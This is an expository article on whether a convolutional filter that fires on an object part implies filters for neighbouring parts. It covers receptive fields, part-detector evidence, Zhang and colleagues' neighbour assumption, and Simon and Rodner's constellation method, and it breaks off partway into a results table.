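# Whether a convolutional filter that fires on an object part implies filters for the neighbouring parts

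## Filters, feature maps and object parts

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is an image-processing program whose numerical settings are learned from examples. It passes an image through a series of layers, most of which contain small pattern detectors, called filters, that measure how well each place in the image matches their pattern. To find out what a network has learned, people often collect the pictures that produce the strongest responses from a single filter. If nearly all of them contain a wheel or a dog's head, they conclude that the filter detects wheels or heads. Some methods of interpretation also assume that when one filter responds to a part of an object, other filters respond to the neighbouring parts at stable relative positions. Whether this is true depends on how a filter's response relates to a place in the picture, and that relation is looser than it appears.

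### From an image to feature maps

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer takes in a stack of grids and puts out a new stack. Each of its filters is a small block of weights, often three cells wide, three cells high and as deep as the incoming stack. At every position the layer multiplies the filter's weights by the numbers beneath them, adds up the products together with a constant, and replaces a negative total by zero. For filter $j$ at position $(u,v)$:

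$$y_j(u,v)=\max\Big(0,\ \beta_j+\sum_{c}\sum_{p=-1}^{1}\sum_{q=-1}^{1} w_{j,c}(p,q)\,x_c(u+p,\,v+q)\Big)$$

Here $x_c$ is the $c$-th incoming grid, $w_{j,c}$ holds the filter's weights for that grid and $\beta_j$ is the constant. The output grid $y_j$ is the filter's feature map, also called a channel. A layer with 512 filters produces 512 feature maps, which become the input of the next layer. Each filter's pattern comes from training, not from a designer. Training adjusts all the weights in small steps to reduce the network's errors on its task, usually naming the main object in a photograph.

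A convolutional filter applies the same weights at every position, so if a wheel produces a high value on the feature map and the wheel moves to the right in the picture, the high value also moves to the right on the map, apart from effects at the borders. Without this property, there would be little point in studying positions on feature maps.

A filter "fires" when its feature map has a high value somewhere, but researchers differ on how high the value must be. *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari, 2016) uses every local maximum on the map, called an activation peak, whatever its height, and treats the height as a confidence score. Other researchers look only at the few images in a large collection that give the filter its highest values. One map can have several activation peaks, and they may fall on different parts of an object.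 *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018) describes filters that both the head and the tail of an object can activate.

### The networks

Much of the evidence about filters and parts comes from a handful of networks. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers and 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.3 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters and thirteen convolutional layers, all with small 3×3 filters. Kaiming He and colleagues introduced the ResNet family of networks in 2015. ResNets add connections that skip over layers, which makes it practical to train networks more than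 a hundred layers deep.

As of 2026, CNNs are no longer the default choice for ambitious work in computer vision. Vision transformers, introduced in 2020, cut an image into patches and compute relations between all of them. Designs of this type now dominate much of the field, and many large general-purpose models use them to process images. CNNs are still used for smaller, more specialised jobs such as medical imaging. *Advanced Deep Learning Techniques for Accurate Lung Cancer Detection and Classification* (2025), for example, lists VGG-16 and VGG-19 among its methods. A vision transformer does not pass its patches through a stack of small sliding filters, so a finding about filters in AlexNet or VGG-16 cannot be applied to it without new measurements.

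### From a peak back to the image

If a filter in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has a peak at some cell of its feature map, which part of the photograph caused that peak?

The input is 224 pixels on a side. The convolutions in VGG-16 preserve the size of the grid, since the network pads the edges with zeros, but after each of the five blocks of convolutional layers comes a pooling step, which keeps only the largest value in each 2×2 square and so halves the grid. Two quantities follow from this. The stride is the distance in the image, in pixels, between neighbouring cells of the feature map. The receptive field is the image region that can influence one cell. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give its width as

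$$r = 1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i$$

where $k_l$ is the width of the filter or pooling window in layer $l$ and $s_i$ is the step by which layer $i$ moves its window. Each layer widens the field by its own window width less one, multiplied by all the shrinking that has gone before. Applied to VGG-16, the formula gives these values at the last convolutional layer of each block:

| Block | Filters | Grid | Stride (pixels) | Receptive field (pixels) |
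|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 224×224 | 1 | 5×5 |
| 2 | 128 | 112×112 | 2 | 14×14 |
| 3 | 256 | 56×56 | 4 | 40×40 |
| 4 | 512 | 28×28 | 8 | 92×92 |
| 5 | 512 | 14×14 | 16 | 196×196 |

The usual way to project a peak back onto the image is to take the centre of its receptive field. For the last row of the table, the centre lies at pixel $16u+7.5$, counting cells and pixels from zero. A peak in column 9 and row 4 lands at about pixel (152, 72), in the upper right of the picture. The receptive field of that cell runs from column 54 to the right edge of the image and from the top edge down to row 169, covering well over half of the photograph. For a cell near the middle, the receptive field covers about 77 per cent. A whole bird 150 pixels long fits inside such a region, so the height of a peak that lands on its head could come from the head, the breast, the branch underneath, or some combination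 of these.

Two peaks that lie two cells apart have receptive fields whose centres are 32 pixels apart, yet the fields share 164 of their 196 columns. Filters that seem to respond to neighbouring parts can therefore, in principle, use nearly the same pixels. In later designs the overlap is total. Araujo and colleagues give a receptive field of 483 pixels at the end of a 50-layer ResNet, more than twice the width of a 224-pixel image.

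Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues tested how well filter peaks locate object parts. They cropped photographs to single objects, ran them through an AlexNet adapted for object detection, and treated the receptive field of each peak in the fifth layer as a guess at a part's location. They scored the guesses by average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding all instances with few false alarms. Even with the best filter chosen for each part, the mean AP over 105 kinds of part was 6.1. They then trained a correction for each pairing of filter and part, which shifted and resized the receptive field's box according to the peak's position and the values in the 3×3 cells around it, and the mean rose to 19.0. The peaks therefore carry information about where parts are, but using much of it requires training on labelled parts to learn how each filter's peaks relate to them.

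They also noticed that the part a filter responds to may lie off-centre in the receptive field, for instance towards the bottom. A constant offset would not harm a study of relative positions, because the distance between two filters' peaks would stay as steady as before, though it would no longer equal the distance between the two parts. An offset that changed from image to image would make the distance between the peaks less steady.

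### The region that drives the response

The receptive field described so far is the theoretical one, the set of all pixels that could affect the output. In practice, a much smaller region has most of the effect, because more paths through the network lead to the output from the centre of the field than from its edges. For example, with two layers of three-cell filters in one dimension, an output cell has a receptive field of five input cells. Three paths lead to it from the middle cell, two from each cell next to the middle, and one from each end cell. Adding layers increases this imbalance.

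Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured a pixel's influence by the derivative of the output with respect to that pixel. They proved that in simplified networks, which do not set negative totals to zero, influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve. The curve's standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers. For $n$ layers of equally weighted filters of width $k$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{n(k^2-1)/12}$. With twenty such layers of width three, the theoretical field is 41 cells wide and the band within two standard deviations of the centre is about 15 cells wide.

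Real networks do not meet the conditions of the proof, but measurements on them also show effective fields much smaller than the theoretical ones. In a ResNet that Luo and colleagues trained to label street scenes, the theoretical field at the top layer was 505 pixels across and the effective one almost 150, up from 100 before training. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) had already measured the effective field by experiment in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. They took the images that activated a filter most strongly, covered an 11×11-pixel square at each of about 5,000 positions in turn, and recorded how much the response changed. In the final pooled layer of a network built like AlexNet and trained on ImageNet, the theoretical field was 195 pixels wide and the measured one averaged 70, or about an eighth of the area. The measured width varied by some 20 pixels from filter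 to filter.

The worry about the bird is thus smaller than the arithmetic for VGG-16 suggests, but it remains. A region 70 pixels wide, in an image about 224 pixels wide, can still contain a bird's head, its neck and a patch of sky. The measured width is also an average over the images that activate a filter most strongly, so it does not show what drove the response in any particular photograph.

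### Parts, pieces of parts and patches without a name

A semantic part is an object region that people name, such as a wheel, a leg or a head. Testing whether filters respond to such parts requires photographs in which someone has marked them. *Detect What You Can*, by Chen, Mottaghi and colleagues (2014), introduced PASCAL-Part, which adds outlines of object parts to the photographs of an older benchmark, PASCAL VOC 2010. *Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB-200-2011)*, by Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), describes CUB200-2011, a dataset of 11,788 bird photographs in 200 categories, with 15 part locations marked in each photograph. Outlines show the extent of a part as well as its position, so PASCAL-Part supports somewhat different tests from CUB200-2011. Wah, Branson and colleagues also warn that some of their images appear in ImageNet, so a network may have trained on the photographs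 later used to test it.

Training rewards whatever features help a network tell the classes apart, whether or not they match the parts named in either dataset. Zhou and colleagues give the example of faces, where the mouth, eyes and nose have functions and names, but the regions that matter for recognition may be different. They add that because the pieces of an object keep a fairly fixed arrangement, many ways of dividing it up would work about equally well for recognition.

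Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues had people examine the filters' strongest responses. Some filters responded to a whole named part. Others responded to a piece of a part, such as the bottom of a bicycle wheel, to a combination of parts, such as a bird's wing and tail, or to a strip where a part meets the background. Any of these may be a discriminative patch, a region that recurs across images and helps the network recognise the class, whether or not it has a name. They tested for this separately by setting a filter's feature map to zero and recording how far the score of the correct class fell.

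The top and bottom of a wheel are neighbours, and two filters that respond to them will stay a steady distance apart as long as the wheel appears at about the same size. That steady distance would be evidence about the shape of wheels, but not evidence that the network relates the wheel to the door above it.

### How filters came to look like part detectors

The belief that single filters detect parts comes largely from pictures. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) visualized what had caused a given activation in a network much like AlexNet. They set all other activations in the layer to zero and ran the network's operations in reverse, layer by layer. They reversed the pooling steps using a record of which cell in each pooling window had held the maximum. This produced an image of the structures that had contributed to the activation. For a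 sample of filters, they printed the images for the nine strongest activations side by side. In the fourth layer, one filter's images showed dog faces and another's showed birds' legs. Images from the fifth layer showed whole dogs and keyboards.

In the same figures, the nine top photographs for one fifth-layer filter had no evident common subject, but the reconstructions suggested that the filter was responding to the grass in the background rather than to an object.

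Zeiler and Fergus also tested whether the network treats the same part alike in different images. They took five frontal photographs of dogs, covered the same part of the face in each, and compared which of a layer's values rose and which fell. A lower score means better agreement between the dogs. In layer 5 the score was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, against 0.107 for randomly chosen regions. By layer 7 the difference had almost disappeared. Five dogs is a small sample. A more important limitation is that the test compares all of a layer's values at once, so it would give the same result if no single filter stood for an eye and the information were spread over dozens of filters.

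Later authors often cite *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) for the same belief, but its pictures describe the output of the network. The paper presents an artificial image that maximises the score of a whole class, and maps of the pixels to which that score is most sensitive. These can suggest that recognising a dog depends on its face, but they don't show whether any one filter detects faces.

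Zhou and colleagues paid online workers to look at the 60 images that activated a filter most strongly, cropped to the region it responded to. The workers named a common theme, marked the images that did not fit it and said what kind of theme it was. In each layer, about 60 per cent of the filters had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their images. Some themes were object parts, and in the network trained on ImageNet their share was highest around the fourth convolutional layer.

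This was a real advance on authors judging the images themselves, which *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) counts as a major limitation of visualisation research. But the workers, too, saw only the images that activated each filter most strongly, and a filter whose highest values all come from buses may still respond to many other things. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) checked a set of filters that earlier work had labelled as object detectors in GoogLeNet, another 2014 network. Of fifteen such filters, twelve had published example pictures that matched their label. All fifteen also responded above zero to more than 70 per cent of the images outside the labelled class.

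## What the assumption claims

When a filter responds to much besides the part in its label, a single activation peak in a photograph could lie on a part of the object, on the background, or on texture. Quanshi Zhang and colleagues proposed to determine which by looking at how other filters respond nearby. They stated their assumption about those other filters twice, about a year apart, and the two statements differ in meaning.

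### The two wordings

The earlier wording comes from Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph*, first released in 2017. They assume that if a peak corresponds to an object part, then some patterns (recurring activation peaks) of other filters "must be activated in similar map positions", and they add "vice versa". They describe these other patterns as sub-regions of the same part.

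In *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* (2018), a later and longer version of the same work, Zhang, Wang and colleagues assume that if a peak represents an object part, the CNN "usually also contains other filters to represent neighboring parts".

The most visible change is from "must" to "usually". A single photograph in which a part's peak stands alone refutes the 2017 wording but not the 2018 wording, which allows exceptions. The next sentence of the 2018 version still uses "must", however, for the requirement that some peaks of these other filters keep certain spatial relationships with the target part.

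The companions changed too. In 2017 the companions of a wheel filter would respond to pieces of the wheel, such as the rim and the hub. In 2018 they would respond to the fork or the frame. This is a much stronger claim about what the network has learned, since a network could have a dozen filters for pieces of wheels and none for anything else on a bicycle. (The older idea lingers, because both versions also treat patterns in lower layers as components of patterns in higher ones.)

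The wording also changed in a less obvious way, from describing other patterns that are active in an image (2017) to describing what the network contains (2018). A network can contain a filter for saddles that does not fire on a given photograph.

Finally, the ambiguous phrase "vice versa" disappeared. It could mean only that the companions require the original peak just as the peak requires them, which doesn't help decide which peaks lie on parts. It could also mean that a peak with such companions corresponds to an object part, which is the reading the method relies on.

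### Four claims in one

The neighbour assumption, as people use it, runs together four claims:

1. The part claim: an activation peak stands for an object part, meaning that the part's presence at that place produced the peak.
2. The company claim: when it does, particular other filters have peaks on the neighbouring parts in the same image.
3. The stability claim: the displacements between the original peak and those other peaks vary little from image to image.
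4. The converse claim: if a peak has companions at stable displacements, it stands for an object part.

The part claim concerns a single peak, so it is weaker than the claim that the filter detects the part. A filter that responds to many kinds of structure can still have a peak that corresponds to a head in a particular photograph. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues distinguished the two claims when they showed annotators the ten strongest responses of each of AlexNet's 256 fifth-layer filters to each of 16 object classes. They counted a filter as a part detector only if it responded systematically to one part.

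A filter's response can peak on a part that did not cause it. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) examines a vision transformer with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as sums of a few recurring features. One feature, labelled "Despair", responds only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face, yet its strongest response lies far from the pills. A manual check of 100 features per layer found few such mismatches in early layers and about 14 per cent at layer 22. A transformer relates every image patch to every other, so that figure does not carry over to CNNs, but a CNN filter whose receptive field is wider than the image could in principle also peak far from the cause of its response.

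The company and stability claims together make up the forward direction of the assumption. The part claim is in the "if" clause of both, so neither can establish it. The company claim can hold without the stability claim. For example, a cat's head and the tip of its tail may both produce peaks in every photograph, but with a different distance between the peaks each time.

The forward direction, that a peak standing for a part has stable companions, doesn't imply the converse, that a peak with stable companions stands for a part. Suppose that 30 of 100 peaks stand for parts and that 27 of those have stable companions. The forward direction then holds in 90 per cent of cases, however many of the other 70 peaks have stable companions. If only 7 of them do, 27 of the 34 peaks with stable companions stand for parts, or 79 per cent. If 42 of them do, because grass and fur also produce steady groups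 of peaks, the figure drops to 27 of 69, or 39 per cent.

The forward direction, that parts have stable companions, supports discarding peaks that have none. The inference is valid if parts must have companions, but only fairly good if they usually do. Keeping the peaks that have companions and calling them parts requires the converse, that peaks with stable companions stand for parts.

### The chance level

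Written as a probability over images of one category, the forward direction becomes something one can measure. Let $A_i$ mean that filter $i$ has a peak that stands for part $a$. Let $R_j$ mean that filter $j$ has a peak on the neighbouring part $b$ in the same image, and $D_{ij}$ that the offset from the one peak to the other lies within $r$ pixels of a fixed displacement $d_{ij}$. Then

$$P(R_j, D_{ij}\mid A_i)=P(R_j\mid A_i)\;P(D_{ij}\mid A_i,R_j)$$

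The factor $P(R_j\mid A_i)$ measures company, which is how often filter $j$ finds the neighbouring part when $A_i$ holds. The factor $P(D_{ij}\mid A_i,R_j)$ measures stability, which is how often the displacement is close enough when $A_i$ and $R_j$ both hold. If the first is 80 per cent and the second is 70 per cent, their product is 56 per cent.

Whether 56 per cent is impressive depends on how often filter $j$ would have a peak at that spot anyway. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has a 14×14 grid. Suppose the tolerance covers a 3×3 block of cells, and filter $j$ has five peaks scattered at random. Ignoring the borders, the probability that at least one peak lands in the block is $1-(187/196)^5$, or 21 per cent.

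In real images, filter activations do not peak at random positions. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) shows that activations at neighbouring patches of a vision transformer depend on one another, because objects and textures extend over many patches. CNNs have a different architecture but process the same kinds of images, so a chance level for their filters should not assume independence either.

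Cropping creates another kind of regularity. Zhang and colleagues cropped their photographs to the object. If the crops tend to put the animal's head at the upper left, each filter will have a favoured spot, and the displacement between two filters' peaks will look fairly steady even if neither follows the object's movements. Along one axis,

$$\mathrm{Var}(x_j-x_i)=\mathrm{Var}(x_i)+\mathrm{Var}(x_j)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_i,x_j)$$

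If the positions of two filters' peaks vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 10 pixels, the displacement between them has a standard deviation of about 14 pixels. If the positions have a correlation of 0.8, that figure drops to about 6. A sensible baseline therefore pairs filter $i$'s peak in one photograph with filter $j$'s peaks in a different photograph of the same category, which keeps each filter's usual positions but removes the correlation between them.

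The claim about "some patterns of other filters" has content only if "some" means the same filter from image to image. In a layer of 512 filters, some other filter will almost certainly have a peak at any given spot in any given image. Even with this restriction, a search through all 511 candidates will find filters that match by chance. At a chance rate of 21 per cent, about two of them would hit the block in at least 10 of 20 images for a single displacement fixed in advance, and a method that also searches over displacements will find more. A fair test uses images that played no part in the search.

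Zhang and colleagues look for the filters for neighbouring parts in the layer above, which adds a further complication. A filter there computes its values from the maps below it, so a strong peak in the lower layer raises the output of any upper filter that gives it a positive weight, at nearly the same place. Some agreement between layers therefore results from this arithmetic and would appear on grass as readily as on a bird.

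### Where the converse does the work

Zhang and colleagues dropped "vice versa" from the text of the 2018 version, but their method still uses the converse claim. In both the 2017 and 2018 versions, they select as part patterns the peaks that keep stable spatial relationships with patterns in the layer above. Their algorithm, the explanatory graph, therefore infers parts from stable neighbours.

Their earlier paper, *Growing Interpretable Part Graphs on ConvNets via Multi-Shot Learning* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2016), relied less on the converse claim. In it, a reliable pattern should consistently represent a sub-part on a few objects whose parts people had marked, appear often in unmarked images, and keep a stable spatial relationship with other patterns. Human labels on 3 to 12 objects therefore helped identify the patterns. The explanatory graph finds its patterns without any part labels,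 so it relies much more on the converse claim.

Simon and Rodner (2015), in *Neural Activation Constellations*, had already made the same inference with filters from a single layer. They kept the filters that fire at consistent relative locations and discarded the rest as background detectors. They acknowledged that assuming a single channel corresponds to an object part was a limitation.

Zhang and colleagues make a similar reversal when they check their results. They assume that if a pattern always responds to the same part, its distance to landmarks such as the head and tail should change little between images. They then treat a steady distance as a sign that the pattern has a clear meaning. But a point on the background just above a bird's back could also keep a steady distance from the head and tail.

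The inference is still used outside CNN filters. *Multi-Part Object Representations via Graph Structures and Co-Part Discovery* (2025) describes a method that cuts images into small segments and groups those that recur with similar spatial relationships into objects. This method also uses a stable arrangement as evidence that the segments belong to a real object.

### Four claims it is easy to confuse it with

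Co-activation means only that two filters respond to the same images, while the neighbour assumption also concerns where in the image they respond. Filters for feathers and for leaves will co-activate in any collection of birds photographed in trees. Simon and Rodner chose not to select filters by co-occurrence because detectors of common background patterns, such as leaves, would probably be selected too.

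Several filters may respond to the same part. The displacement between their peaks is then close to zero and very stable. The 2017 phrase about "similar map positions" fits this situation well, but filters that share a part are no evidence that the network has a filter for anything next to it.

One filter may respond to several parts. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a filter that responds to both the head and the neck of a horse. Its two peaks may stay a steady distance apart, but this doesn't satisfy the neighbour assumption, which requires other filters to respond to the neighbouring parts.

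A network that detects parts in a stable arrangement does not necessarily use that arrangement to classify. Horses have their heads at the end of their necks, so filters for heads and necks will have peaks in that arrangement even if no later layer uses the peaks' positions. Finding out whether the network uses the arrangement requires an intervention, such as scrambling the image.

### Hard cases

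In a close-up of a cat's face, a filter that responds to whole cat faces has a strong peak, but the neighbouring parts, the neck and body, lie outside the frame. The 2017 wording still holds, because the eyes and nose are pieces of the face and are visible. The 2018 wording holds only as a claim about what the network contains, and is false as a claim about this image. The close-up is also a problem for the stability claim, because the eye and the nose may be 80 pixels apart, compared with 10 in a photograph of the whole cat. Cropping doesn't remove this difference, because the box around a close-up contains only the face.

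A similar difficulty arises when a car is half hidden behind a van. The natural repair is to expect a neighbouring part's filter to fire only where that part is visible. Simon and Rodner build this into their model, which treats a part as hidden when its filter's map is zero everywhere and does not penalise hidden parts. But the map can also be zero because the filter failed to respond to a door in full view. If every zero map counts as occlusion, the claim that filters for neighbouring parts fire together can never fail. Testing it requires independent labels of which parts are visible.

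Fur creates the opposite problem. A filter for long fur and a filter for brown fur will both have peaks all over a bear's flank, so any short displacement from a peak of one will probably end near a peak of the other. By that criterion the fur has stable neighbours, and under the converse claim each patch of it counts as a part. Using only the highest peak on each map may well reverse the result, since that peak can move from shoulder to rump between photographs. Whether fur counts as a part therefore depends on how the peaks are measured, which is not specified in either wording. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that separating textural patterns from filters remains difficult.

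A network could classify bicycles by their wheels alone, with filters for rims, hubs and spokes but none for saddles, frames or handlebars. Its wheel peaks would correspond to wheels, so the part claim would be true. The 2017 wording would also be true, since the filters for the pieces of the wheel occur together, but the 2018 wording would be false. Such a network involves no contradiction, and its rim filter would respond to rims just as well without a saddle filter. The assumption that parts come with neighbours is therefore an empirical claim about what training produces, and does not follow from what it means for a filter to respond to a part.

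### Why it is plausible anyway

The best reason to believe the stability claim is that objects have regular layouts. When a bicycle moves across the picture, its parts move together, so the filters' peaks do too, and the displacement between them stays the same. Changes in size and angle alter that displacement in proportion to its length. If the object appears 25 per cent larger, parts 100 pixels apart move 25 pixels further apart, and parts 20 pixels apart move only 5. If it tilts by 30 degrees, the end of a 100-pixel displacement moves by 52 pixels and the end of a 20-pixel one by 10. Near neighbours are therefore the best place to look for stability, but under a fixed tolerance they would also look stable whether or not the network had learned anything about layout.

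The usual argument for expecting a filter for one part to come with filters for neighbouring parts is that training rewards learning many cues. *Towards Understanding Why FixMatch Generalizes Better Than Supervised Learning* (2024) illustrates this with cars. Most photographs show both a wheel and a front light, but a few show only one of them. A network that has learned only wheels will misclassify the photographs that show only the light, so it would gain accuracy by learning both.

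When a class has two cues, a network won't necessarily learn both. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) call data of this kind multi-view and analyse how a simplified two-layer convolutional network learns from it. They prove that if a share $\mu$ of the images shows only one cue, a single trained network reaches zero error on its training images but gets between $0.49\mu$ and $0.51\mu$ of new images wrong. That is about what one would expect if the network had learned one of the two cues for each class. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) summarises their explanation, which is that the network memorises the training images it can't yet classify without learning any further features. Averaging the outputs of several networks trained from different random starting points reduces the error to at most $0.01\mu$,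 because different networks learn different cues.

Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments on real networks support their theory. Ten ResNet-34 networks, trained separately on the small photographs of the CIFAR-100 collection, averaged 71.66 per cent correct, and their combined output reached 76.85 per cent. These accuracy figures don't show which cues each network had learned. But Allen-Zhu and Li also report that standard networks such as ResNets use the multi-view structure during training in the way their theory describes, which makes the wheels-only network much less hypothetical.

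*Gradient Starvation* (2020) explains how a network can fail to learn some useful features. Training adjusts the weights in response to errors, so once a network gets an example right using one feature, that example changes the weights little, and the other features may never develop. In a toy problem with two useful directions in the data, a network with 500 hidden units learned to use only one of them when one was enough. Neither longer training nor several changes of method altered this.

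Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. In 2020, Shah and colleagues joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph of a car or truck, so that either half was enough to give the answer, and every network they trained ignored the photograph. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) used the same task, but identified a network's most important features by the top-ranked components of its spectrum, and found that networks generally do respond to the photograph. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026), Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues argue that networks move from simple shortcuts to more complex features as training data increases, once the better predictions outweigh the added complexity of the model. They confirmed the predicted order on a partly synthetic benchmark. If they are right, the assumption that a filter for one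 part implies filters for its neighbours should be safer for a network trained on a million photographs than for one trained on a few thousand.

Most of the networks that Zhang and colleagues studied had both kinds of training. Their VGG-16, for instance, was trained first on ImageNet and then on the much easier task of telling one animal category from background images. The easier task gives the network little reason to develop filters for every part of a bird. But it already had filters from ImageNet, and one that responds to a bird's feet may exist because it helped the network recognise a quite different category. The 2018 wording would then be true of birds mainly because of what the network had learned from other categories.

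## Groups of filters that fire in a fixed arrangement

The idea of recognising objects by the arrangement of their parts is older than the CNN. Computer vision researchers call a model that does this a constellation model. *Object Class Recognition by Unsupervised Scale-Invariant Learning* (Fergus, Perona and Zisserman, 2003) describes a well-known example. A general-purpose detector marks distinctive spots in each photograph, and the model learns which spots recur with the same appearance, relative size and relative position. The difficulty is matching spots across photographs, because the detector's output doesn't indicate that a spot in one photograph and a spot in another are both headlights. The program has to search through possible assignments of spots to parts, and the amount of computation this takes grows exponentially with the number of parts.

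CNN filters largely remove this difficulty. A given filter responds to the same pattern in every photograph, so a program can compare its peaks across photographs directly and only has to choose which filters to keep.

### Matching filters to labelled bird parts

In *Part Detector Discovery in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Simon, Rodner and Denzler (2014) used human labels to match channels to object parts. They examined the 256 channels in the last pooled layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For each channel, they computed a gradient map, which records how strongly a small change in each pixel would alter the channel's total output. They fitted two bell-shaped clusters to the influential pixels and took the centre of the more prominent one as the channel's location. Then, for each of the 15 parts labelled in CUB200-2011, they picked the channel whose location was closest to the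 part on average.

On test photographs, the chosen channels located the marked parts with an average error of 17 per cent of the diagonal of the box around the bird, or 16 per cent if the search stayed inside the box. A network trained only on the bird photographs had an error of 36 per cent, so the useful filters came from training on ImageNet.

Only five channels were the best matches for the 15 parts. Channel 208 was the best match for eight of them: the beak, crown, forehead, nape, throat, breast and both eyes. Another channel was best for the belly and both legs, a third for both wings, and the back and the tail had one each. The procedure always returns a best channel, even when the match is poor, and the tail's best channel missed by 33 per cent even inside the box. The match between channel 208 and the breast is therefore weak evidence that the channel detects breasts. It probably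 responds to something about the head, and no other channel locates the breast more accurately. By this measure, the network has no separate filters for the beak and the throat, although they are neighbours.

The part that channel 208 locates best depends on how the channel's location is defined. It comes closest to the throat when its location is taken as the cluster centre, and closest to the eyes when the single most influential pixel is used instead.

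### A hidden root and a shift for each filter

A year later, Simon and Rodner introduced a method that didn't use the part labels. It was the first to search a CNN for a spatially consistent group, a set of filters whose peaks keep stable positions relative to one another across images.

They also start from gradient maps. For channel $p$ with output values $f^{(p)}_{j,j'}$, the map at pixel $(x,y)$ of image $I$ is

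$$m^{(p)}_{x,y}(I)=\frac{\partial}{\partial I_{x,y}}\sum_{j,j'}f^{(p)}_{j,j'}(I)$$

The pixel with the largest absolute value becomes the channel's part proposal, $\mu_{i,p}$ for image $i$. This places the peak at the pixel with the most influence, instead of at the centre of a receptive field. It also allows each channel only one location per image, so a filter that responds to both wheels of a bicycle has to settle on one of them. (The explanatory graph can use several peaks from the same map.)

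The model then supposes that each image has a root, a reference point $a_i$ that nobody has marked. Each selected channel has a shift vector $d_{v,p}$, its ideal offset from the root. Since a car seen from the front shows different parts from a car seen from the side, the model has several views $v$, each with its own selection of $M$ channels and its own shifts. If a channel belongs to the view, its peak should lie near $a_i+d_{v,p}$, with errors that follow a bell curve. If it doesn't, its peak may lie anywhere. Assuming the same spread of errors for every channel, Simon and Rodner reduce the problem to finding the values that minimise

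$$\sum_i\sum_p\sum_v s_{i,v}\,b_{v,p}\,h_{i,p}\,\lVert\mu_{i,p}-a_i-d_{v,p}\rVert^2$$

The three switches are each 0 or 1: $s_{i,v}$ assigns image $i$ to view $v$, $b_{v,p}$ selects channel $p$ for that view, and $h_{i,p}$ is 0 when the channel's map is zero everywhere. The ideal displacement between two selected channels $p$ and $q$ is $d_{v,p}-d_{v,q}$, in which the root cancels out.

The program puts every root at the centre of its image, chooses views and channels at random, and then repeats four updates until the selection of channels stops changing:

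1. Set each channel's shift to the average offset of its peak from the root.
2. In each view, keep the $M$ channels with the smallest total squared error.
3. Move each root to the average of the positions that the kept channels imply, $\mu_{i,p}-d_{v,p}$.
4. Assign each image to the view that fits it best.

Because the result depends on the starting point, they ran the procedure five times and kept the best solution.

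### Three channels and two images

Suppose there are two photographs, each 100 pixels square, and a single view that keeps two of three channels. One channel peaks on a bird's head, one on its feet and one on a leaf. Between the photographs, the bird moves 20 pixels right and 10 down, while the leaf channel's peak jumps across the picture.

| Channel | Peak in image 1 | Peak in image 2 | Error with roots at the centre | Error after moving the roots |
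|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | (30, 30) | (50, 40) | 250 | 0 |
| Feet | (40, 60) | (60, 70) | 250 | 0 |
| Leaf | (80, 20) | (10, 80) | 4,250 | 5,300 |

With both roots at (50, 50), the head's offsets are (−20, −20) and (0, −10). Their average, (−10, −15), becomes its shift. Each offset differs from the shift by 10 pixels across and 5 down, which gives a squared error of 125 per image and 250 in total. The feet have the same error and the leaf a much larger one, so the program keeps the head and the feet. Both of these channels imply a root at (40, 45) in the first image and (60, 55) in the second. Once the roots move there, they match the bird's change in position between the images, the head and feet fit exactly, and the leaf fits worse than before. Selecting channels by co-occurrence would not have excluded the leaf, because its channel fires in both photographs. Simon and Rodner rejected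 that method for this reason.

Groups that have nothing to do with an object's layout can still satisfy the objective. A channel that responded to a date stamp in the same corner of every photograph would start with an error of zero, and two such channels would form a perfect constellation around a root that stayed in the same position in every image. Ten channels that all peaked on the bird's eye would also fit perfectly, because the formula has no term that favours channels being spread out. The formula also adds up errors without dividing by the number of images in which a channel is active. A channel that fires in only one image of a view therefore has zero error, since its shift can match that image exactly.

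With so few photographs per model, there is a real risk that some channels appear to keep a stable arrangement only by chance. CUB200-2011 has about 30 training photographs per species, and Simon and Rodner fitted a separate model to each species, with five views of ten channels. Each view's ten channels were therefore selected from AlexNet's 256 using about six photographs on average. For classification, Simon and Rodner used the ten channels that the models had selected most often across all the images, which reduces the risk somewhat.

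### How much the arrangement helps classification

Simon and Rodner measured whether their selected channels helped with classification, not whether the channels landed on the same parts from image to image. They cropped square patches around each selected peak, ran these through the network, and gave the resulting features to a simple classifier along with those of the whole image. They compared this with using the whole image alone and with choosing the channels at random. The table gives the accuracies in per cent, and its last column is the difference between the two before it. VGG-19 is a slightly deeper version of VGG-16.

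| Dataset and network | No parts | Random channels | Constellation | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
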